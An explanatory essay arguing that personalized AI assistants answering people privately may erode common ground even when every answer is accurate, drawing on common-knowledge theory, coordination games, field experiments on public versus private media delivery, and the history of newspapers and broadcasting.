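# Personalized AI assistants and the loss of common ground even when each answer is accurate

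## What is the difference between everyone knowing a fact and everyone knowing that everyone knows it?

AI assistants answer users' questions in conversation, and many personalize their answers based on known or inferred information about the user. People now ask them about public matters that they once followed in newspapers and broadcasts. A newspaper or broadcaster gave a large audience the same content, and each person could assume that others had seen it. An assistant answers one person at a time, and no one else sees the answer. Much of the worry about this change concerns false or slanted answers, but even if every answer is accurate, people may all be well informed and still not know what they can take for granted with one another. They need to know this to argue, plan and decide together.

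A council wants to close a street to through traffic. Ana, who keeps a shop there, asks her assistant about the plan and learns where the new loading bay will go and that there is a public hearing on Thursday. Ben's son has asthma, so Ben's assistant tells him mostly about exhaust fumes and mentions the hearing in the last line. Carla asks about parking and learns that permits will cost more and that she can object at Thursday's hearing. All three answers are accurate, and all three people know about the hearing. But Ana doesn't know whether Ben has heard about the hearing or the loading bay, and Ben doesn't know what Ana has heard either.

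The hearing is *shared knowledge* on this street: each person knows of it, whether or not they know that the others do. It would be *common knowledge* if everyone knew of it, everyone knew that everyone knew, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the step from one to the other with a class of students who each arrive knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think that she alone knows. Then one of them says aloud that the instructor told him so. Nobody has learned anything about the instructor, but now each student knows that the rest know, and knows that they know this about her. (The vocabulary varies. The encyclopedia calls the students' first condition "mutual knowledge", a phrase that other writers keep for the second.)

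The remark changed the students' *second-order beliefs*, their beliefs about what other people know or believe. A sender can affect these beliefs just by changing how a message is delivered. With *public information*, each recipient can see that the others receive it too, while with *private information*, a recipient cannot tell who else has received it, even if everyone has. Experimenters have compared the two kinds of delivery while keeping the content the same, but the logical distinction is much older than the experiments.

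The psychologist Steven Pinker illustrates the difference with Hans Christian Andersen's story about the emperor's new clothes. In *Why Authoritarians Fear Common Knowledge*, an excerpt from his book *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows* (2025), he observes that the boy who called the emperor naked told the onlookers nothing they couldn't see. But because he said it where they could all hear, each now knew that the others knew, and their deference turned to ridicule. *Do You Know What I Know?*, a New Yorker article on the book, explains that everybody already had a low opinion of the emperor but nobody wanted to be the only one to voice it, and draws the political lesson that common knowledge makes collective action possible.

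The barbecue problem, an old puzzle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also retells, shows that a public statement like the boy's can supply information and not only courage, even when everyone already knows the fact stated. Three friends eat spare ribs, and two of them, Cathy and Mark, get sauce on their faces. Each can see the others' faces but not their own. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy, and that he will keep ringing a bell until the messy ones have wiped their faces. All three already knew that someone was messy. But Cathy did not know that Mark knew it, because if her own face were clean he would be looking at two clean faces. After the announcement, she can reason that if she is clean, Mark will realize he is the messy one and wipe his face at the first ring. When he doesn't, she concludes that she is messy too. Mark reasons the same way, and both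 wipe their faces at the second ring. The announcement told them nothing new about the sauce, but without it neither could have worked out that their own face was messy.

### A hearing that nobody wants to attend alone

Suppose the council will listen to two neighbours but dismiss one. Ana and Ben each gain 1 if both attend on Thursday. Anyone who attends alone loses 2, for the wasted evening and the reputation as the street's complainer, and anyone who stays at home gets 0. This is a *coordination problem*, in which each person wants to act only if enough others do too. If Ana thinks Ben will come with probability p, her expected gain from going is p − 2(1 − p), or 3p − 2. That is at least zero only when p is at least 2/3.

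Suppose Ana knows all the facts but gives Ben an even chance of turning up. Her expected payoff from going is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so she stays in. If she puts his chance at 90%, her expected payoff is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so she goes. Her decision changes because she expects something different of Ben, even though the road is the same in both cases.

To get to 90%, she needs more than confidence that Ben is informed, because he faces the same decision as she does. Suppose she is 90% sure that he knows about the plan and the hearing. If he knows, he will come only if he expects company, and suppose she thinks that only 50% likely. His chance of coming is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%, and her expected payoff is 0.45 − 1.10 = −0.65, which is worse than when she gave him an even chance. With Ben 90% likely to know, she would have to think him at least 74% likely to expect company before she decided to go. His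 expectation is a belief about whether she will come, which depends on what he thinks she believes about him.

Common knowledge of the hearing would not force the two neighbours to go, either. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis discusses hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them take part, and who can otherwise each catch a rabbit. Always hunting the stag together is a convention if each hunter stays because he trusts the others to stay. Always catching rabbits is also a convention, since no hunter gains by waiting for the stag alone. The neighbours could likewise know everything about each other's knowledge and both stay home, each correctly expecting the other to. Common knowledge removes one obstacle to acting together but leaves others, such as habit, mistrust or a bad precedent.

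### The electronic mail game

The economist Ariel Rubinstein built a game in which no finite part of the endless chain is enough. In *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), two players face one of two possible coordination games, and only one of the players learns which. The version below uses Ana and Ben as the players and keeps their payoffs.

The council cancels the hearing more often than it holds it. Anyone who turns up when there is no hearing loses 2. Only Ana finds out whether the hearing is on. If it is, her computer automatically sends a message to Ben's, his confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance of getting lost, say 1 in 100, and the exchange stops when one does. Afterwards, Ana and Ben each see only how many messages their own computer sent.

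1. If the hearing is off, Ana's machine sends nothing and she stays at home.
2. If Ben's machine has sent nothing, then no message reached him. Either the hearing is off, or it is on and the very first message went astray, which is far less likely (under 1 in 100). Ben stays at home.
3. If Ana's machine has sent one message, she knows that the hearing is on, but no confirmation has come. Either her message went astray (a 1% chance) or it arrived and Ben's reply went astray (99% of 1%, a shade less). So the odds are slightly better than even, about 50.25%, that Ben saw nothing, in which case he is in the position of step 2 and stays at home. His chance of coming is below one half. She needs two thirds, so she stays at home as well.
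4. If Ben's machine has sent one message, he knows that the hearing is on and that Ana knows. But no second message has come from her, and by the same arithmetic it is slightly more likely that his own confirmation went astray than that her next message did. In that case Ana is in the position of step 3, and stays at home. So does he.

The same argument applies to two messages, three messages and every higher number. With these odds the machines send 100 messages on average before one fails, so Ana typically knows that Ben knows that she knows, through dozens of layers, yet neither of them ever goes to the hearing. If the hearing were common knowledge, both could reasonably go. Rubinstein concludes that even when many statements of the form "she knows that he knows that she knows" are true, people can be in a very different situation from common knowledge.

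Hardly anyone would behave like this. Two friends who have exchanged a couple of confirmations go, and nobody reasons through an induction a hundred steps long. The game has also been criticized as theory. In *Do Conventions Need to Be Common Knowledge?*, Binmore (2008) argues that its result depends entirely on an unnecessary simplifying assumption, and that common knowledge does not belong in the definition of the conventions by which people regulate their daily lives. That may well be right about the highest levels of knowledge about what others know, but the lowest levels are harder to dismiss. In step 3, a person knows something but has no sign that the other person knows it, and she stands to lose by acting alone. Her hesitation makes sense without a long induction. The neighbours with their private answers are, if anything, one level lower, since none of them has even sent a message.

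### How a visible event does the work

Taken literally, common knowledge requires an endless chain of people knowing what others know, which no one can hold in mind. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, getting through just the first four levels would mean checking 30 separate statements for two people, 340 for four, and more than 11,000 for ten. Yet people still manage to meet for lunch and drive on the same side of the road. Some writers have rejected the whole notion of common knowledge because the chain is impossible to complete.

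Lewis had an answer to this from the beginning. He defined common knowledge by its source, and the psychologist Herbert Clark later took over the definition for his account of conversation. *Common ground*, as Clark uses the term, covers the facts and assumptions that people can take for granted with each other because some visible basis shows that all have them. In the chapter *Common ground* of his *Using Language* (1996) Clark sets out three conditions for such a shared basis. Suppose that the council clerk reads out the date of the hearing at a street meeting. The meeting is a shared basis for the date if:

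1. everyone in the group has the information that the basis holds (each neighbour was at the meeting);
2. the basis indicates to everyone that everyone has that information (each could see the others sitting there);
3. the basis indicates the fact itself to everyone (the clerk read out the date, and they heard it).

The chain follows from just three conditions. Ana was at the meeting, so she has reason to believe the date. Being there also gave her reason to believe that Ben was there. If she supposes that he draws the same conclusions from the meeting as she does, she has reason to believe that he has reason to believe the date. This step can repeat without limit. Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, stresses that Lewis's chain consists of reasons to believe, which are not mental states, so the chain can be infinite without anyone having to work through it. Lewis came to regret the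 name "common knowledge", since his definition doesn't ensure that what people have in common is knowledge, or even true.

The step from Ana's conclusion to Ben's requires assuming that the two share enough background and draw inferences in much the same way. Lewis stated this assumption without proving that the step follows from it, and Vromen treats it as an extra axiom. Without it, the step can fail. If the clerk had read out the date in planning jargon, Ana might have followed every word and seen Ben in the next chair, but still wondered what he had understood.

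Clark's example of a shared basis is a beach where he and his son stand looking at a conch shell. The scene includes both the shell and each one's awareness of the scene. In a contrasting example, he and his son both believe they have an understanding that he will be home at six. Clark relies on a note he left that his son never read, and his son relies on a different note, which he left and Clark never got. They believe the same thing, and each believes it is common ground, but Clark holds that neither is justified because they have two separate bases instead of one shared basis. Ana and Ben, with their two assistants, are in much the same position, even if both answers give the date of the hearing in identical words. Ana's answer indicates the date to her, but Ben has no information that her answer exists. It therefore fails the first condition and can't indicate to either of them what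 the other has read.

In Clark's account, the bases for common ground vary in quality, and people grade their common ground accordingly. Father and son have excellent evidence that there is a shell between them and poor evidence that both know its age. Only an omniscient observer could say what two people really have in common. Each of them acts on a belief about it, which can be wrong. If one thinks they have been looking at a snail shell and the other thinks it was a conch, they may not find out until one of them mentions it later. A user of an assistant could make this kind of error in either direction, by supposing that everybody on the street got the same answer or that nobody else asked.

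For a large group, then, common ground has to come from bases that many people can see, or from what members of a community assume any other member knows. In *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground*, Ye, Jung and colleagues (2026) suggest that such a basis yields perhaps a few steps of the chain in practice. A few steps are enough for most purposes, provided they rest on something everyone can see. The paper also simulates how common ground might grow out of many separate conversations.

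### Nearly common knowledge

Somebody at the street meeting was looking at his phone. If common knowledge is all or nothing, one inattentive neighbour is enough to prevent it, as Rubinstein's game might suggest. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (1989), by the game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet, defines an approximation that replaces knowing a fact with believing it with at least some probability p. A fact is *common p-belief* in a group when each member gives it a probability of at least p, gives a probability of at least p to everyone in the group doing so, and so on at every further level.

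This endless chain also has a finite equivalent, which resembles Lewis's. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has happened. A fact is common p-belief when some p-evident event has happened and everyone believes the fact with probability at least p whenever that event happens. In the mail game, no such event exists for any p above one half. However many messages have gone through, someone at the lower edge of any candidate event thinks the other person is probably one step further down.

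A small change in how the message is delivered fixes this. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players in the same way, instead of one player informing the other, and the players can coordinate as long as messages fail rarely enough. A clerk could play that role by writing to both Ana and Ben whenever the hearing is on. If each letter has a 10% chance of getting lost, then when Ana gets hers, she thinks it 90% likely that Ben got his. The arrival of both letters is thus a 0.9-evident event, and 0.9 is well above the two thirds that each neighbour needs, so both can follow the rule of going if their letter arrives. With their payoffs, this would still work if a third of the letters got lost.

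When the hearing is on, both neighbours attend 81% of the time and one attends alone 18% of the time. Each still does better on average (0.63) than by staying in. To ensure that neither ever attends alone, they would need common knowledge, which is necessary for perfect coordination (Morris and Shin's 1996 survey, *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*), although most public life works with less.

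A hundred messages between Ana and Ben achieved nothing, while two unreliable letters from the clerk achieved most of what they needed. The letters work because both neighbours know that the clerk writes to both. If Ana received the same letter, accurate and certain to arrive, but did not know whether the clerk wrote to anyone else, she would again have to guess what Ben knew.

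## Does it matter whether people receive the same information publicly or privately?

In theory, whether a person goes to a public hearing after receiving an accurate letter can depend on whether she knows that her neighbours got it too. To test this, a researcher has to keep the content fixed and change only what the recipients can see of one another. Researchers have tried this with small sums of money in online games and with a soap opera in a Mexican village. Public delivery mattered in both, but trials in Burkina Faso and Saudi Arabia changed what people did by other means.

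### The butcher, the baker and the loudspeaker

Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, paired up online players as a butcher and a baker. The baker can make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit, or hot dog buns for a larger one, but the buns pay only if the butcher makes hot dogs. The butcher faces the same kind of choice, and hot dogs are worth making only on days when their price is high. The experimenters paid the players according to what both chose. They varied how the news of a good price arrived:

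1. *Private knowledge*: a messenger tells the baker the price and leaves her in the dark about what the butcher knows.
2. *Shared knowledge*: the baker also knows that the butcher has heard the price, but the butcher doesn't know that she has.
3. *Shared knowledge with one more layer*: the butcher knows that the baker has heard, and she knows that he knows this, but he is unaware that she knows about him.
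4. *Common knowledge*: a loudspeaker announces the price to the whole market.

Lead author Kyle Thomas said in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) that about 15% of players tried to work together with private knowledge, 50% with shared knowledge and 85% with common knowledge. His co-author Steven Pinker gave slightly different figures in a 2016 lecture. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* reports them as about 10%, just under half and about 90%. The research consisted of four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

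The low figure for private knowledge is unsurprising, because a butcher who has heard nothing has no reason to make hot dogs. The difference between shared and common knowledge is more informative, because both players know the price in either case. The loudspeaker adds no information about hot dogs, but cooperation rises from about half to well over four fifths when it is used. The players did not reason as exhaustively as those in Rubinstein's mail game, who would never take the risk with a finite number of layers of knowledge. They seem to have treated shared knowledge as partial reassurance, and the extra layer in the third condition hardly added to it.

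A loudspeaker may work so well because people don't count layers of knowledge at all. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) tested whether people who see something happen in the open conclude that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without limit. In one study, 57 participants watched cartoons of two library guards, Sally and Edward, who both notice a student spilling coffee. In one version, bookshelves hide the guards from each other. In another, each guard sees the other notice the spill. The participants then read a thought of Edward's with 18 layers of "she knows that I'm aware that she realizes", too many to follow, and chose between three commentators. One said the guards have such knowledge however many layers are added, another said they don't, and the third didn't know. The unlimited answer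 was chosen by 89.5% of participants when everything happened in the open and 17.5% when the shelves hid the guards from each other. A companion study with written stories and 60 participants found a smaller difference, with 63.3% choosing that answer for public events and 23.3% when only one character knew about the other.

The samples are small, and the participants judged cartoon guards rather than making their own decisions. Still, the 17.5% matter because they were wrong. Guards who cannot see each other don't know what the other knows. The mistake is easy to make. De Freitas and Pinker made a version of it while designing the study, and Huang caught it. Someone who gets a private answer might likewise assume that everyone else has heard the same thing. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) describes groups that rely on shared knowledge as prone to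 coordination failures.

### An audio drama in a Mexican village

Participants in a hypothetical game about a baker and a butcher don't have to live as neighbors afterwards. Arias (2019), in *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*, studied the question in San Bartolomé Quialana, an indigenous community of about 2,500 people in Oaxaca, where violence against women was widespread. Working with UNESCO and a regional organization in 2013, he used a 57-minute soap opera about a young husband who is loving at first and gradually becomes violent.

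Arias treats a social norm as a coordination problem. A woman who objects to a neighbour's violence risks being shamed or shunned if nobody joins her, so she wants to object only if enough others will. On this view, a broadcast can both persuade each listener and let each listener know what the others have heard, while a private recording can only persuade.

The village had a loudspeaker on the roof of the town hall, which until then had mostly advertised things like bricks and livestock. Hills blocked its sound from part of the village. Arias used this accident, together with random invitations, to form four groups, and then surveyed 340 people in 200 households:

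- *Community meeting* (96 people surveyed). These households lived within the loudspeaker's reach, and the team invited them to hear the drama together in a cafeteria beside the town hall.
- *Village loudspeaker* (82 people). They also lived within reach and could hear the same broadcast at home, but got no invitation.
- *Private CD* (59 people). They lived out of reach, and the team brought them the drama on a CD.
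- *No drama* (103 people). They lived out of reach and received nothing.

To keep the CD private, the fieldworkers called it a pilot, hid the material meant for other households, and hinted to each household that it might be the only one to get a copy. They left a short questionnaire and collected it a couple of hours later. Judging by the answers, every household listened. Only about a quarter of the invited households came to the meeting, while others listened from outside the cafeteria or from home. Arias compares people by whether they were invited, regardless of whether they came. That is reasonable here because the invitation itself told people that the whole village was about to get a broadcast.

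The table gives his estimates after adjusting for age, sex, education and distance from the town hall. The first three rows and the index are in standard deviations, and the other rows are in percentage points. An asterisk marks a result that would arise less than 5% of the time if there were no real difference.

| Outcome | Meeting compared with CD | Meeting compared with no drama | Loudspeaker compared with no drama | CD compared with no drama |
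|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that violence against women happens in Quialana | +0.35 | +0.29 | +0.42* | −0.10 |
| Thinks the community sees it as a serious problem | +0.65* | +0.63* | +0.43* | −0.14 |
| Expects the next generation of men to be less violent | −0.42* | −0.23 | −0.20 | +0.17 |
| Would teach a child that chores are men's work too | +16* | +9 | +3 | −6 |
| Would interrupt a beating or call the police | +20* | +14* | +10 | −4 |
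| Signed a petition for a women's support group | +20* | +16* | +1 | −3 |
| Index of all six | +0.50* | +0.35* | +0.19 | −0.12 |

The meeting has its largest effect on people's second-order beliefs about the community, as the theory would predict. Comparing the meeting with the CD, Arias estimates an effect on the index of 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.39 without the adjustments.

Listening in private had no detectable effect on any outcome. With only 59 people in the CD group, the estimate for the index is compatible with effects from about −0.5 to +0.2, so a small benefit remains possible, but one as large as the meeting's is unlikely. The characters in the script said that the citizens of Quialana *believe* beating women is wrong, rather than simply that it is wrong. The CD households' view of their neighbours' beliefs did not detectably change, even though they had heard a claim about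 those very beliefs. They had no sign that any neighbour had heard the claim, let alone agreed with it.

The loudspeaker alone gave mixed results. People within its reach changed their view of the community about as clearly as those invited to the meeting, but they were hardly more likely to sign the petition than people who had heard nothing. Arias suggests that being sure who else is listening may matter, and that people may also have talked after the meeting. People listening at home cannot tell how far a loudspeaker carries. The project's local partners had assumed that nearly everyone could hear it and were surprised by the gap in its coverage.

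People invited to the meeting thought it less likely than the CD group did that the next generation of men would give up violence, which Arias did not expect. He suggests that the broadcast may have taught people both that their neighbours reject violence and how common violence is, while the drama mentioned no hotline or other way to act. Or people may have foreseen that more women would speak out and that some men would retaliate. His data can't settle which explanation is right. The evidence for this result is also weaker than for the others. When people invited to the meeting are compared with people who heard no drama, the difference is about half as large and could be due to chance. The CD group was a little more hopeful than the people who heard no drama, which explains part of the larger gap.

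### How far to trust the village result

The study's main weakness is that hills determined who could hear the loudspeaker, so access to the broadcast was not random. Arias assigned invitations at random within each area, so the finding that the CD did no better than nothing comes from a randomized experiment. But both public groups lived within range of the loudspeaker and the other two groups lived outside it, so every comparison of public with private delivery also compares two parts of the village. If people near the town hall already thought differently about violence, that difference would appear in the table as an effect of the broadcast.

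There are some grounds for thinking the two areas did not otherwise differ. They looked alike in a 2012 housing survey, almost everyone in the village had been born there, and the results hold among households within 300 metres of the town hall. These facts make the comparison plausible, but the areas could still have differed in a way that nobody measured.

People's survey answers may also differ from what they do at home. Someone who knows that the whole village has heard the drama also knows which answers now sound right. Arias concedes this, but replies that a change in what people are willing to say is already a change in the norm. This is a fair reply about norms, but it doesn't show whether men hit their wives less often.

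The CD is an imperfect stand-in for an AI assistant. The fieldworkers hinted to each household that it might be the only one to get the CD, whereas a person who asks an assistant about a local controversy doesn't know who else has asked. The CD group was therefore more isolated than most users of an assistant would be. A cleaner test would give every household the same CD and tell a random half that all the households had received it.

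In *How Media Influence Social Norms*, a policy brief on the study, Kumar concludes that information campaigns should emphasize public delivery more than private. That is a sensible reading of the results for norms like this one, but it goes too far as advice for information campaigns in general. Arias himself thinks private persuasion might work better on less sensitive subjects, where social pressure matters less.

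### Information that works without an audience

A radio campaign in Burkina Faso increased contraceptive use mainly by informing people, even though contraception there is subject to social pressure. In *Mass Media and Contraception Use*, Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen (2026) randomly chose eight of 16 local radio stations to carry a family planning campaign. It ran for two and a half years, with ten short spots a day and three phone-in programmes a week. The researchers also gave radios to randomly chosen women who had none at home. In the areas with the campaign, getting a radio raised contraceptive use by 5.3 percentage points, or 16%.

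The campaign increased women's knowledge of family planning by 0.12 standard deviations and made them worry less about side effects that modern methods don't have. Their views on gender roles and on the ideal number of children did not change, so norms had little to do with the campaign's effect. It had the largest effect on women who already used contraception, often inconsistently, and on women who wanted no children but used no contraception.

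The campaign was a broadcast, so the trial doesn't compare public with private delivery. But a woman who learns what an implant does and doesn't do to her body can use that knowledge even if no one else has heard it, so the same programmes might well have worked if women had listened to them privately on a CD.

Radios had the opposite effect in areas without the campaign, where they lowered the use of contraception by 4.6 percentage points, or 14%. Among women who wanted no more children but had not been using contraception, the drop was 8.7 points, and the number of children they wanted stayed the same. Glennerster and colleagues conjecture that the radio put pressure on women to behave like the majority, who don't use contraception. Much of the ordinary programming was debates and call-in shows, in which callers voiced the prevailing local views. If the conjecture is right, learning more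 about what others thought made these women less likely to do what they wanted. The campaign may then have succeeded partly because its programmes mainly replaced debates and call-in shows, although the rise in knowledge suggests that the content of the new programmes was the main reason.

### Learning in private what other people think

The callers in Burkina Faso may have given a fair picture of local opinion, but in other places people misjudge what their neighbours think. In *pluralistic ignorance*, most members of a group hold a view but believe that most others do not. The emperor's subjects were in this situation until the boy spoke up. It can keep a norm going long after most people have stopped believing in it, because each person conforms and the others mistake that for agreement. Arias points out that a broadcast could therefore change behaviour without persuading anyone, because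 people who already rejected the norm would learn that they were not alone.

People can learn what others think without a public announcement. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott studied married men in Saudi Arabia, in sessions of about 30 men from the same area, many of whom knew one another. Most of the men privately supported women working outside the home, but they underestimated how many other men did. The researchers chose some of the men at random and privately told each of them how many of the others supported it. These men then became more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service.

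This is evidence against any claim that private information cannot shift a norm. The Saudi men and the CD households in Quialana both heard privately what others believed, but only the Saudi men acted differently. One likely reason is that a count of real men's answers is a better guide to opinion than a line in a soap opera. The kind of action may also matter. A couple can look for a job by themselves, and if the husband worried that other men would disapprove, learning that they don't removes that worry. Several of the acts in the Quialana survey, such as confronting a violent neighbour, are riskier to do alone.

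Whether public delivery matters depends on what a person needs to know about other people before she acts. For many decisions, such as whether to use an implant or how to apply for a parking permit, she needs to know nothing about them. For these, an accurate private answer is as good as a broadcast, and it may be better if it fits her case.

Decisions that depend on other people are harder, and for these it matters whether a person is worried about others' opinions or their actions. Imagine a school where 80 of 100 parents would like to keep smartphones away from their children until age 14, but each believes that only 30 feel this way. One mother is in the same position as the Saudi men, because she is afraid only that the other parents will think she is a crank. If the school writes to her privately that 80 parents share her view, she stops worrying and her child goes without a phone.

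Another mother doesn't care what anyone thinks of her, but she doesn't want her child to be left out, so she will hold off buying a phone only if at least half of the other parents do. The same private letter is much less use to her. She learns from it what the other parents want, but not whether they got the letter too. Those who didn't will still expect only 30 families to hold out, so they will buy phones. If she thinks most parents didn't get the letter, she will buy a phone as well, even though 80 parents would have preferred not to. If the head teacher reads out the figure at a full parents' evening, each of the 80 can see that the rest have heard it, and holding out becomes a reasonable bet. An AI assistant that gave all 100 parents the correct figure one at a time would leave her in the same position as the private letter did, unless she knew it was telling the others too.

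## What did newspapers and broadcasting supply besides information?

A head teacher can read out a figure to 100 parents in one hall, but a city or a country can't gather in one place. For much of the twentieth century, newspapers and broadcasters came closest to providing a substitute. They gave large audiences the same content, at the same time, with visible evidence that other people were receiving it. Newspapers also left a lasting record that anyone could consult later. These four things usually arrived together, but some can be present without the others. For example, the households in Quialana that got the CD heard the same drama as everyone else but had no sign that anyone else was listening.

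### One paper, one morning

The political scientist Benedict Anderson explained the first two by comparing printed matter with sugar in *Imagined Communities* (1983), his book on the origins of nationalism. He points out that a pound of sugar is a convenient quantity that people use up whenever they like, whereas a printed book is a distinct object, identical in every copy. A newspaper is a book of this kind that is out of date by the next morning, so nearly all its readers read it within the same few hours.

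In the 1990s the web made it easy for readers to put together a daily paper with only the stories that interested them. David Weinberger, the head of a web marketing company, objected in 1995 that such a paper would lose one of the newspaper's main strengths, and the game theorist Michael Chwe quotes him in *Rational Ritual* (2001). Weinberger argued that a document that is the same for everyone who receives it sets a baseline for what the members of a community ought to know. If the council announces Thursday's hearing in the local paper, Ana can expect Ben to know about it even if he skipped that page, and Ben can't fairly complain that nobody told him.

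Timing matters because people have to act by a certain date. Suppose the council announces the hearing on a Monday, and every neighbour will eventually see the notice. If they all see it in Monday's paper, Ana can count on Ben having seen it by Wednesday night. If each of them instead finds it on a web page on a random day out of the next ten, there is only a 30% chance that Ben has seen it by then. With the payoffs used earlier, Ana will go only if she thinks Ben is at least two thirds likely to come. So she stays at home, even though the notice is accurate and everyone eventually reads it.

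Israeli television was an extreme case of people watching the same news at the same time. *Zapping in the Holy Land*, a study of the arrival of cable there, notes that the country had a single station from 1968 until the 1990s. Nearly all families watched the station's nine o'clock news, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Studies An Anthology*, which calls the programme a kind of national campfire.

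### How a reader knows that others are reading

Reading the same newspaper on the same morning creates common ground only if the readers are aware of one another. Anderson describes newspaper reading as a mass ceremony that each person performs silently and alone, confident that thousands or millions of strangers are performing it too. The reader gets some of that confidence from seeing other people with exact copies of his paper on the subway, at the barber's and next door. This is almost a shared basis in Clark's sense, but another passenger may have bought the paper for the football and not read the same stories.

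Chwe looked for the value of this awareness in the price of television advertising. He calls a good "social" when it appeals more to each buyer as the number of other buyers grows. Job-listing websites are a pure example, since job seekers and employers each want to use the site that the other uses. The seller of a social good therefore wants each viewer to know that many others have seen the advertisement, and viewers of a popular show can assume this. A battery maker, by contrast, only needs to reach people who use batteries, so several small shows work as well as one big one.

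To test this, Chwe looked at 119 brands that advertised on the three big American networks in October 1988, February 1989 and July 1989. He classed 18 of them as social: thirteen beers, two computer brands, a pizza chain, a wine and the U.S. Army. On average, these brands advertised on shows watched by 7.1 million households, compared with 5.6 million for the other 101. They also paid $10.20 per thousand households, while the others paid $5.40. For the same money, they could have reached roughly twice as many households by advertising on the shows that other brands, such as deodorants, used.

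The beer companies may have paid more because they wanted a different kind of viewer, so Chwe adjusted for the age, sex, income and location of each campaign's audience, and for the share of households that saw at least one of its commercials in a month. The extra price social brands paid fell from $4.29 per thousand households to $1.17, still a premium of around 20%. Nearly three quarters of the original gap thus had to do with these other differences, and only the rest could be a payment for common knowledge. Popular shows might also make commercials more memorable or make a product look better. Chwe replies that this would help batteries as much as beer, so it doesn't explain why social brands in particular pay for popular shows.

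This is weak evidence for a general law. Most of the social brands are beers, and Chwe concedes that he may have measured something about beer drinkers. His sample wasn't random, and the prices are estimates based on what the networks reported. His list of Super Bowl commercials from 1989 to 2000 covers more kinds of product and fits the same pattern. It has 86 commercials for beer, 71 for soft drinks and 70 for cars, but only two for breakfast cereal, even though cereal makers advertised widely on television and account for 27 of the 119 brands in his network data.

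A large audience is worth less to such advertisers if its members don't know about each other. Virginia Postrel's column on Chwe's work, *From Weddings to Football, the Value of Communal Activities*, gives the example of Yahoo, then a leading web portal, which had trouble earning as much from advertising as a television show with the same number of viewers. She suggests that this may be because Yahoo's users were unaware of each other and might be looking at different parts of the site. That is a guess about one company, but if it is right, it also applies to the users of an AI assistant, however many there are.

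### A record that anyone can consult

Before printing, scribes copied texts by hand and modernized the language without noticing. Anderson stresses that a printed book kept a permanent form, so readers in different places and centuries could look at the same words. Back issues of a newspaper provide the same kind of fixed record for public events. Someone who moves to Ana's street in the autumn can look up what the council announced in the spring. Two neighbours who remember the announcement differently can check it, and an error stays in print where other readers may notice it.

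Broadcasting was better than newspapers at reaching everyone at once, but what it reported was much harder to check afterwards. A family that missed the nine o'clock news in 1970 had no practical way to watch it later and had to ask someone who had seen it.

### An experiment with real news

It is hard to test whether news coverage gets a country talking about the same thing at the same time, because editors tend to choose stories that people already want to discuss. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, got round this by persuading news outlets to let chance decide when they published. They recruited 48 American outlets, most of them small, and 33 of these took part in the main experiment. Each round went as follows:

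1. The researchers picked one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, climate or abortion.
2. Two to five outlets volunteered, agreed on a specific subject within that area, and each planned an article about it.
3. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, and chose one of the two at random. The outlets published their articles in that week, usually on the Tuesday, and carried on as normal in the other.
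4. The researchers compared how many Twitter posts people wrote about the whole policy area in the two weeks.

The researchers ran 35 rounds between October 2014 and March 2016. On the first day, the articles increased the number of posts by 19.4%. Over the week they led to 13,166 extra posts, equal to 62.7% of an average day's volume, or about 10% of the week's. The effect had faded by the sixth day. The number of different people posting also rose by 23.9% on the first day, so the increase didn't come only from the same people posting more. The effects were about the same for Democrats and Republicans, for men and women, and across regions. The researchers concluded that the national conversation was a single one, at least among people who used social media.

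That is a large response to about three articles in small outlets. It supports the idea that news media do more than inform individuals, since the articles drew thousands of people into a public discussion of a broad subject in the same few days. The posts were also visible, which gave others a sign of who was following the issue.

However, the experiment compared coverage with no extra coverage. Every reader got the articles publicly, as usual, and some may have posted only because they had learned something interesting, without considering who else had read it. The outlets would have had to spread the same articles over several months in some rounds to measure the effect of common timing, and send them privately to a similar number of readers to measure the effect of visibility. The study also provides little evidence about people who never post.

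### What nostalgia leaves out

The sociologist Elihu Katz, founding director of Israeli television in the 1960s (Galili, 2016, *Public Television*, an interview with Katz), argued in a 1996 essay that the multiplication of channels was weakening the foundations of liberal democracy. In his view, mass television had given people a central meeting ground, where they watched the same programmes and joined the same debate about where society should go, but it had all but stopped doing so except during occasional great events. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a related argument about the internet in *Republic.com* (2001). He held that a diverse society needs a range of common experiences and will find its problems harder to deal with if each citizen can filter out everything she didn't choose.

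People have similar feelings about the entertainment of the period. RealClearBooks' *AI and the End of Common Culture*, an essay excerpt, recalls that 106 million Americans watched the last episode of the comedy *M\*A\*S\*H* in 1983, and that everyone could then assume nearly everyone else had seen shows like *Dallas*.

If people did assume that others had watched the same programme, they were often wrong. The United States had about 234 million inhabitants in 1983, and more than half of them didn't watch even *M\*A\*S\*H*. Ordinary programmes had much smaller audiences. In Chwe's data from 1988 and 1989, the average advertising campaign ran on shows that reached about 6 million of the country's 90 million households, or one in fifteen. Part of what the networks supplied was the impression that more people were watching the same thing than actually were. That impression can still be useful,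 because if two colleagues each expect the other to have watched a show, one of them will bring it up and they will soon find out whether both did.

A more serious objection is that the few networks that chose what Americans watched in the 1950s and 1960s pushed dissenting voices to the margins. The historian Stephen Mihm raises it in a Times Leader column, though he also credits those networks with holding back polarization. The newsreader Walter Cronkite used to end his broadcasts with "that's the way it is", as if there were no other version. Mihm points out that many civil rights that people now take for granted began as ideas far outside the mainstream.

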